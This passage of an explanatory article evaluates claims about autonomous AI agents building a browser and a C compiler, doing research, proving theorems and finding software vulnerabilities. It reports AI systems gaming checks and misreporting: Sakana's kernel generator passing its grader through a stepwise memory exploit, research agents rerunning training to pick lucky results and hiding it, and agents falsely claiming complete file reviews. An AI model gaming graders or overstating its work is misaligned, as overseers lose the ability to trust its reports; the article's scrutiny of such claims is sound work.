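embedding-shapes also pointed to the project's failing automatic checks, but such failures can have dull causes. On another Cursor project, an imitation of Excel, a commenter counted 247 successes in 160,469 runs of the checks. The commenter's explanation was that the account had exceeded its spending limit.

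The phrase "from scratch" drew more criticism. In FastRender's public list of outside packages, programmers recognized parts of Servo, an existing browser engine that Mozilla began. pavlov called FastRender a "non-functional wrapper for Servo". The table compares the parts that Truell named with what Lin and the commenters later reported about the code.

| Part in Truell's post | Where it came from |
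|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo's parser |
| CSS cascade (which style rules apply) | The agents' code, with a Servo package for matching rules to parts of a page |
| Layout | The agents' code for text blocks and tables; an existing library, Taffy, for two newer methods |
| Text shaping | HarfBuzz, an existing library |
| Painting | The agents' code, on top of existing graphics libraries |
| JavaScript engine | The agents' code, added to a copy of Lin's own earlier parser; switched off |

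Truell's description was therefore wrong about HTML parsing and text shaping, and it included a JavaScript engine that was not running. The "wrapper" charge was wrong too. Taffy's developer looked at the older layout methods and thought they were custom code, similar to Servo's but not the same.

### Lin's explanation

Simon Willison, an independent researcher who tests AI tools and writes about them, interviewed Lin in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Lin told him that Cursor used the browser as a large, well-specified goal for studying the harness and never meant it to be usable. The harness ran about 2,000 agents at its peak.

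Lin had deliberately allowed temporary errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have kept the agents waiting for one another. An agent could leave a small error, and another would usually fix it a few commits later. New errors appeared about as fast as old ones disappeared. This could explain the 100 failed builds, because a project that always has a few new errors may hardly ever compile, even if no single error lasts long.

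The agents had also picked nearly all the outside packages. Lin's instructions had not specified which parts they should write themselves. One agent brought in QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to use until other agents finished theirs.

Tolerating errors is reasonable in an experiment, but it doesn't excuse publishing a broken version. Cursor could have waited for a clean build and told readers which one it was. A version that compiled appeared on January 16, and Lin described it as a more recent snapshot of the system's progress. embedding-shapes noticed that the author names on recent commits kept changing, and suspected that people had repaired the code by hand. The names aren't conclusive evidence, since agents can also commit under several accounts.

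Truell said that the browser "ran uninterrupted for one week". Lin said that nobody can steer a run once it has started, and that the longest lasted about a week. But the research project took about three weeks, and Lin had begun the browser as a personal project in November. People also wrote the instructions and split the work into separate streams. The phrase "with no human help", from Fortune's headline on Goldman's article, fits a single run better than the whole project.

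### The browser on screen, and a smaller rival

By January 19 Cursor had added build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, which he described in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, though the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, with one closing quotation mark repeated in several places. He took these glitches as a sign that FastRender was not just displaying pages with somebody else's engine. He had predicted an AI-built browser by 2029 and was very surprised to see one this capable so early.

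In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page. With JavaScript off, all were usable but a little slow. "Largely correctly" was a fair description of how simple pages looked, but "quickly" overstated their speed. Another developer, who had spent two hours fixing the first public version, said some pages took a minute to load.

The press was less careful than Cursor's own staff. The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* that the swarm "delivers a working browser", while a Cursor engineer told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

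embedding-shapes then built a browser too, using a single Codex agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 1.6 million lines for FastRender. The smaller browser used no outside Rust packages, although it left the drawing of text and images to the operating system. On Willison's blog it got the layout, colours and an icon right but missed one picture.

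The comparison shows that a basic browser doesn't require a swarm or a million lines of code. Line count isn't good evidence of ability, since a program can be long because it repeats itself. But an experienced engineer directed the single agent throughout, while Lin's agents ran unattended, and FastRender's code covered more of what a browser does. Lin claimed that hundreds of agents can make "real progress" together. To test how much the extra agents contributed, Cursor would have to give a smaller team the same task and budget, and Lin's post reports no such test.

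### A compiler for $20,000

Anthropic published its compiler on February 5. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for C, the language of the Linux operating system and much other basic software. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in model fees. According to Carlini, the compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" suite of GCC, the standard free C compiler.

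Carlini listed the compiler's limitations in the same post. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for this step, over Linux's limit of 32, so it called GCC instead. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in the demo video. Some projects did not compile. The compiled programs were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimizations off. Towards the end, new features kept breaking existing ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

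The $20,000 does not include Carlini's time. The agents wrote the code, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment.

### How GCC helped the agents find their mistakes

Carlini wrote that the program checking the agents' work had to be "nearly perfect", or Claude would solve the wrong problem. This is a familiar risk when tests can pass without the task being done. A C compiler is an unusually good task in this respect because programmers have spent decades writing test suites for C. The tests are mostly independent, so each agent could work on a different failing test without getting in the others' way.

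Linux was harder, because compiling it is one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference:

1. The harness picks some of the kernel's files at random for Claude's compiler, and compiles all the others with GCC.
2. It combines the results and checks whether the kernel works.
3. If the kernel works, the bug is not in the chosen files. If it fails, the harness recompiles some of the chosen files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down the suspects.
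4. Different agents get different files, so they find different bugs and can work at the same time.

The search is fast because each round halves the number of suspect files. One outside tester compiled 2,844 C files for this kernel, and a single faulty file among that many would be found in at most 12 rounds. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were combined, and these needed a further search.

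The method works only because a correct compiler already exists. Most new software has no finished version to compare with, and the customer may not know exactly what it should do. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, adds that compilers have a well-documented, layered structure that suits models trained on large amounts of source code. The project is therefore good evidence about rebuilding known software to a precise specification, but much weaker evidence for Carlini's suggestion that agents could take on "entire, complex projects".

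Browsers have detailed specifications too, and Lin's agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. The two projects differed most in how they handled broken code. When Claude began to break working features, Carlini added stricter checks to block such changes. Lin allowed broken changes so that thousands of agents could keep working.

### "Hello world does not compile"

The first complaint on the compiler's GitHub page arrived within hours. The example in Anthropic's instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", did not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. The complaint drew 288 thumbs-up and over 200 comments, some from programmers joking that their jobs were safe. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a detailed comparison of the compilers from that week, explains that the program needs two standard files that normally come with a compiler, and Claude's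 compiler looked for them in the wrong folders.

The fault was embarrassing, and somebody should have tried the example on a clean machine, but it had little to do with translating C. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* describes a tester who compiled a series of small programs on a Google cloud machine. The programs worked, and most of them begin just as "Hello world" does. Their results were right in ten areas of the language and matched GCC's to the last digit on the floating-point tests.

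*CCC vs GCC* also reports an attempt to build Linux. Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 unresolved references and produced no kernel. The article concludes that Anthropic's Linux claim "needs a footnote", though Carlini had already disclosed that the assembler and linker were buggy and that the demo had used GCC's. The tester used GCC only for the 16-bit step and for files already written in assembly language, so those faults probably caused the build to fail. The test doesn't show whether the kernel would have started with GCC's assembler and linker.

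### Where the 158,000-fold slowdown comes from

*CCC vs GCC* reports that programs built with Claude's compiler could run 158,000 times slower than with GCC. This figure comes from a single SQLite query, which searched for rows in one table with no match in another. The query took 0.047 seconds with SQLite compiled by GCC and 7,432 seconds, or just over two hours, with SQLite compiled by Claude's compiler.

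That query was one of 42 database operations in the benchmark. The full set took 10.3 seconds with GCC's optimizations off and two hours and six minutes with Claude's compiler, 737 times as long. The one query accounts for about 98% of the longer time. The other operations took roughly two minutes with Claude's compiler and ten seconds with GCC, a difference of about 12 times.

The article's explanation does not account for the extreme case. It estimates that each step of the query is about four times slower, and another two or three times slower because the bulkier code doesn't fit in the processor's fast memory, and that this adds up over a billion steps. But if every step takes 12 times as long, the whole query also takes 12 times as long, however many steps it has. The GCC version also could not have carried out a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, so it must have taken a shortcut. Perhaps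 a compilation error made the other version miss the shortcut, even though it still returned the right answer.

Other tests found much smaller differences. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, covers eight C programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for measuring processor speed. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran timed a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer.

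| Source | What ran | Compared with | Result for Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CCC vs GCC* | One SQLite query | GCC, optimizations off | 158,129 times slower |
| *CCC vs GCC* | All 42 SQLite operations | GCC, optimizations off | 737 times slower |
| *CCC vs GCC* | Simple SQLite operations | GCC, optimizations off | 1 to 7 times slower |
| Chips and Cheese | Eight SPEC programs | GCC | More than 70% of performance lost on average |
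| Gnanasekaran | Simulator | GCC, optimizations on | 2.76 times slower |
| Gnanasekaran | Simulator | GCC, optimizations off | 12% faster |

So a typical program seems to run several times slower than with GCC, and a few run far slower, mainly because Claude's compiler keeps moving values to memory and back. GCC would hold them in registers, the processor's small and very fast storage. Carlini's warning about inefficient code was accurate for most of these programs and slightly too harsh for Gnanasekaran's. Still, a database built with Claude's compiler could take two hours to return an answer that GCC's version gives at once.

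### Broken programs that compiled anyway

A compiler should also reject programs that break the language's rules, or at least warn about them. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* reports on six deliberately broken programs. GCC flagged all six, while Claude's compiler flagged only two. It accepted a line that stored text in an integer variable and a call that passed three values to a function that takes two.

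*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, by a veteran compiler writer, reports the same weakness. The compiler handled rare features of C that the writer had collected for a book, but it missed many errors that the C standard requires a compiler to report. The article suggests that Claude learned mainly from published code, which seldom contains such errors. The choice of tests may also have contributed, because a compiler that never checks for these errors can still build valid programs such as Linux, SQLite and Doom.

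Carlini's list of limits did not include the missing checks. A programmer who relied on the compiler might not find a mistake until the finished program malfunctioned.

### Lattner's review and Regehr's random tests

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, read the compiler's code and history. He called it "real progress" and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He found nothing new in the design, which follows textbook practice and resembles LLVM and GCC. He also thought several choices were meant to pass tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its tests.

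The 99% pass rate doesn't resolve that objection, because the agents worked through failing tests during the project. The rate is closer to a score on practice questions than on a held-out test. Random programs are a better check. Regehr's research group makes two programs that generate random C code for testing compilers. Regehr (2026) cites an early trial in which Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. In these cases the compiler reported no error, and the finished program gave a wrong result.

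Regehr then ran random programs until one went wrong, cut it down to a few lines, asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler, and repeated the process. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each generator produced no wrong results. At 95% confidence, that rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 67,000 for programs from either generator.

This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Lattner's criticism. If the agents had built something that could only pass its tests, which Regehr had thought a real possibility, 11 repairs would not have been enough. But his generators use only part of the C language, and because they produce valid programs, they could not detect the missing error checks. He considered the original bugs basic and said a serious compiler would not have them. He also judged that Claude's compiler was not "even a useful prototype" for people who work on production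 compilers.

Lattner also questioned how independent the work was. Carlini had called it a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access. The term usually means that the programmers have not seen the code they are replacing, but Lattner believes Claude was trained on GCC and LLVM and effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* reports that a search for some of the compiler's comments elsewhere found no matches. This is evidence against word-for-word copying but doesn't rule out translation. Lattner did not object to learning from older compilers, since he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

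### What each company disclosed

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Code and history | Public | Public |
| Working version at launch | No, but one followed within two days | Yes, though its first example failed on some systems |
| Test results | None | 99% on most suites |
| Cost | "Trillions of tokens", no price | Just under $20,000 in model fees |
| Outside software | Described as "from scratch" | Stated where it relied on GCC |
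| Limits | "Still has issues" | Five, with details |

Cursor's claim ended up smaller than the one in Truell's post. The agents had produced a browser that displayed simple pages recognizably, but it used several borrowed parts and had no working JavaScript. That was still a notable result for January 2026, and Cursor could have avoided most of the criticism by naming a version that compiled and listing the outside packages.

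Anthropic's claim held up much better under testing. Testers confirmed that the compiler handles a great deal of real C code, and their complaints about speed and linking largely repeated Carlini's own list. They also found the missing error checks and the mistranslated programs, which he had not mentioned. They could do this because they had the code, which also let Regehr fix 11 of the bugs.

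## Agents announced as scientists and mathematicians

Several companies have announced agents that do research on their own. Anyone could build Anthropic's compiler and find some of its faults within hours, but a research paper is harder to check. It can look complete even though the experiment it describes didn't test the idea, and an expert may need days to notice. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form.

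### A research paper for $15

In 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, announced the AI Scientist, which it said would "automate the entire research lifecycle". The system generates ideas in machine learning, runs experiments, writes papers about them and reviews the papers. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper. The company acknowledged "occasional flaws" and said the system needed no human help "except for initial preparation".

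Sakana also published the code, so outsiders could try it. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a topic from their own field, saving energy in recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, did the hands-on work.

The AI Scientist can't start from a question alone, so Baumgart first spent about 15 hours writing a working experiment for it to modify. The team also had to supply two example ideas, and the system added ten of its own.

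The AI Scientist judges whether an idea is new by running keyword searches in a database of papers. It rated all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small portions of data. The team knew that its own two ideas were not new either, so these served as a test of the novelty check. The database contained papers that used exactly the same name for one of them.

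Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of the others produced meaningless results. One experiment tested e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by repeating a model's test fewer times. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five repetitions, but its code always used two and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to give better results, which Beel and colleagues call impossible, since it can only save energy. In another paper, the system called an algorithm energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

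The system wrote papers on all seven experiments that ran. Four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper had five references, and only five of the 34 references across all the papers dated from 2020 or later.

Sakana had said that the system's reviewer worked "with near-human accuracy". The reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, which was the right verdict, but it missed their most serious faults. Beel and colleagues then gave it ten human-written papers, half of which a conference had accepted, and it rejected nine. Their account of the tenth is inconsistent, so the reviewer agreed with the conference on either four or six of the ten, compared with five for a program that rejected everything.

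The test supported the claim about cost. The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and each took about 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compare the results to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment, but call the system's degree of autonomy remarkable. They tested one topic with one small dataset and a model from May 2024, so the failure rates may not apply to other uses of the system, let alone to newer systems.

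Sakana submitted three papers written by the next version of its system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. The human reviewers did not know who or what had written them. One paper scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why such a result is weak evidence. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap enough that a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 2% chance of acceptance, a hundred papers at $15 each would cost $1,500 and give the developer an 87% chance of at least one acceptance. In Sakana's case,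 the number of submissions is at least public.

### Kernels that did nothing

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Language models propose kernels, and an evolutionary search keeps the best and tries to improve them. Sakana claimed "speedups as high as 10—100x" over the kernels in PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). Sakana's report (corresponding author Lange) described the accompanying collection of kernels as "verified".

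Sakana released the kernels too, and X users soon began testing them. One reported that the system's code ran three times slower, not faster. OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer posted that Sakana's code was "wrong in [a] subtle way", according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a copy of a TechCrunch story. Another user, main_horse, found that the system had cheated its grader.

The grader should have compared each kernel's output with the correct answer. Sakana explained that the system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid this check in a number of cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this kind on KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana used. It works roughly as follows:

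1. The grader runs a reference program, which writes the correct answer into the chip's memory.
2. The grader frees that memory for other uses but does not erase it.
3. The kernel asks for space for its own answer, receives the same piece of memory, and does nothing.
4. The grader reads that memory, finds the correct answer, and passes the kernel.

An evolutionary search favours whatever scores best, so a kernel that runs extremely fast because it does nothing can displace correct kernels that are only slightly faster than PyTorch's. The largest speed-ups in a collection like this are therefore the first ones to check by hand.

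Sakana responded within days. Its statement, which the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, credits main_horse. Sakana said it had made the grader more robust and was revising its paper and results. The electronics site Hackster put the company's apology above its original article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. The TechCrunch story said the system "didn't work", whereas Sakana had admitted to cheating in a number of cases and Import AI still found some of the results impressive. The story also described the claim as a speed-up of up to 100 times in training AI models, but the passage quoted in Import AI makes a much smaller claim, about single kernels. If an operation takes 10% of training time, making it 100 times faster shortens training by just under 10%.

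### Inventing a training method

Models have improved greatly since Sakana's announcements. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a harder test of whether they can do research, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

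Epoch AI expressed each result as a share of SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%, but its technique made training much slower, and part of the gain came from an unrelated trick. At similar training times and without the trick, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol could look at. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, contrary to the model's claim.

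The trick was to repeat almost identical training runs and keep the best result. Suppose a useless technique's scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who sees only that run will think the technique works. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention reruns at all. Both write-ups also explained at length how the techniques worked, although the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

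Before Epoch AI finished, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, again without saying so. It had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", so it probably did not arrive at the idea independently. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper, and the result still fell short of the original. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out.

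SDPO is a success that Epoch AI selected after the fact, so the 15% does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. Many researchers who set out to invent a training method presumably fail and publish nothing. A proper human baseline would give several researchers the same starting code and the same 3,000 hours. The misleading write-ups are a problem whatever the baseline, because a person has to recheck each result before using it.

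Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported a similar result from its own test of research agents without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best resembled published ones. The company also found that models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, so one model's failure is weak evidence that another will fail.

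### Graded by the researchers who had done the study

Epoch AI could measure success with a number, but for many research questions, nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked researchers who had already spent months on a question to grade an agent's answer to it. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public and gave an agent the central question of each. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could use the web freely, since the answers weren't on it.

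The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and further credit for running experiments.

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
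| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested the ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

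Each agent finished with time left and had spent less than half of the budget for model fees, although the instructions encouraged using it. The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. Over dozens of revisions, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of running a better experiment.

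Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They have released the reviews and many of the agents' files so that other experts can judge, but are withholding one of the papers and its detailed logs while the human study is unpublished. They also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the harness caused them. But the tests covered only two questions, and no human newcomer tried to answer them in six days.

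The review article *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting correctness, novelty, human help and cost separately instead of asking whether a system is a scientist. Separate reporting suits these results, since the agents were good at the engineering and poor at deciding what to do. An agent that can't run a project alone can still speed up research a great deal by helping a researcher who makes the decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a November METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

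### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

A researcher who hands work to an agent usually reads its final report, not the whole transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such reports can be trusted. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as the code of a payment service or a set of mathematical proofs. All the files would fit in the model's context window, so the task is long but feasible.

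Smyth and colleagues searched the transcripts for text from each file. They used a lenient test, counting a file as opened if a single line found nowhere else had appeared in front of the agent. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files and judged whether the report was honest about any gaps.

The study covered 12 models, most of them run 100 times each. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

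| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Grok-4.6 skipped files in more than half of its runs and let the user assume it hadn't. A test that counted only false statements would still rank it as the most honest of these four.

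Runs that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the collections. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% and runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file, though users who were told about a gap at least knew that somebody had to look again.

Telling an agent to share the work among subagents (copies or helpers that it directs) increased the number of files opened but did not make the reports more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete did not disclose that they were incomplete.

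These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and interconnected because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. A user with three short files should expect far fewer problems. The team's November summary, *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, also compares agents' reports with their transcripts, a check that a developer could run automatically on every task.

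### Ten Erdős problems

A public website tracks the huge number of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still unsolved. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. The mathematician who runs the site called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

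Finding the papers was useful. A problem can stay on a list of open problems for years because the list's keeper hasn't come across the paper that solves it, and a model that finds the paper saves someone from solving the problem again. But OpenAI had presented the model as a mathematician when it had shown only that the model could find existing solutions. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because the proofs were correct.

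Later results are also hard to confirm as new. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, 14 of which turned out to be in earlier papers. The other 18 may well be new, but a failed literature search cannot prove it. A model may also have reproduced a solution from its training data without citing a source, in which case even the transcript would not show the model searching for it.

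### A counterexample that anyone can check

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem is about operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another and respect addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator never moves anything out of. When a globe spins, for example, points on its axis stay on the axis and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane, so both are invariant.

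The question is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the entire space. A bounded operator cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, and a Hilbert space has lengths and angles much like those of ordinary space. A subspace is invariant if the operator maps it into itself, and closed if it contains the limits of its own sequences. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long.

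Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument go into a file. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A Lean proof covers every case that the theorem mentions, whereas the grader for Sakana's kernels compared outputs on particular inputs. A skeptic can also run the check on another computer, to which the model that wrote the proof has no access.

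An outside group, Go Check Yourself, audited the proof within days. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the proof without running Anthropic's scripts and put it through three separately written checkers, in case one had a bug. All three accepted it. The group also searched for "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof, and found none. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

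A kernel does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one announced. The most likely mistake here would have been to prove the result for a Banach space, a more general kind of space that has lengths but not necessarily angles. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, so the result would have been old, but the kernel would still have accepted a correct proof of it. Go Check Yourself therefore traced each term in the theorem back to its definition and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces.

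This part of the check needs a person who understands the problem, and it does catch mistakes. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that accompanied OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. A kernel would still pass such a file if the file proved what it did state. In October 2026 OpenAI also withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day because of a sign error, which a kernel catches when the file states the right theorem.

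The whole check still takes far less work than reviewing an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had spent months on each question, so they could study only two. No kernel can check whether an agent chose a suitable dataset or gave up on a good idea too early.

Some coverage of the invariant subspace proof was more cautious than it needed to be. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"), reported that the machine check had succeeded and that it was now up to the scientific community. The question is settled, though mathematicians still have work to do, such as finding out what else the construction is good for.

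People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. In November 2026, Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accept that proof, but nobody has read it or can explain why it works. People can read the five-page proof and learn from it.

### What the kernel leaves open

A proof assistant's kernel can't establish that a proof is new. For the invariant subspace problem, novelty is not much in doubt, because specialists had been looking for an answer for decades and would have noticed one. Far fewer people follow an obscure Erdős problem, so a claimed solution is much more likely to be a rediscovery.

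The kernel's check also doesn't establish who did the work. Anthropic credits the proof to an internal Claude research model and says that its researchers read and confirmed the proof and improved the presentation. If that is all they did, their help was modest. To check this, an outsider would need the transcripts, which would show who chose the approach and whether anyone gave the model hints or told it that an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

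The number of attempts is also missing. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer to the invariant subspace problem, because one correct proof is enough and Lean's kernel can distinguish it from failed ones. But a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's budget on having the model try another problem needs to know how many problems it has tried and failed to solve, and the Lean file doesn't show this.

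## Claude Mythos Preview, a model most outsiders could not test

Anyone with a computer can rerun the Lean check on Claude's five-page proof. Eight months before that proof, Anthropic made a claim about Claude Mythos Preview that hardly anybody could check, because the company had decided not to release the model. The claim was about hacking, so software makers, banks and governments had to judge it before they could try the model themselves.

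### The announcement of April 7

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview "can find software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans". The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* (2026) reproduces the post. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic claimed a leap in two separate abilities, finding flaws and exploiting them. As evidence, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

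Anthropic gave access to the model to members of a program called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on sale. Anthropic (2026) names 11 outside partners in the program, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) adds that the access came with $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it limited access because the software industry needed time to prepare. Simon Willison accepted this reason in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

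### The British government's test

The best check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had early access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI has given models the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023. AISI could therefore compare Mythos Preview with older models on tests that Anthropic had not chosen.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a deliberately insecure system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

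The harder kind is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. On a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck and never finished.

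With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, though on a real network a failed break-in may alert somebody. AISI's simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had given the model network access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

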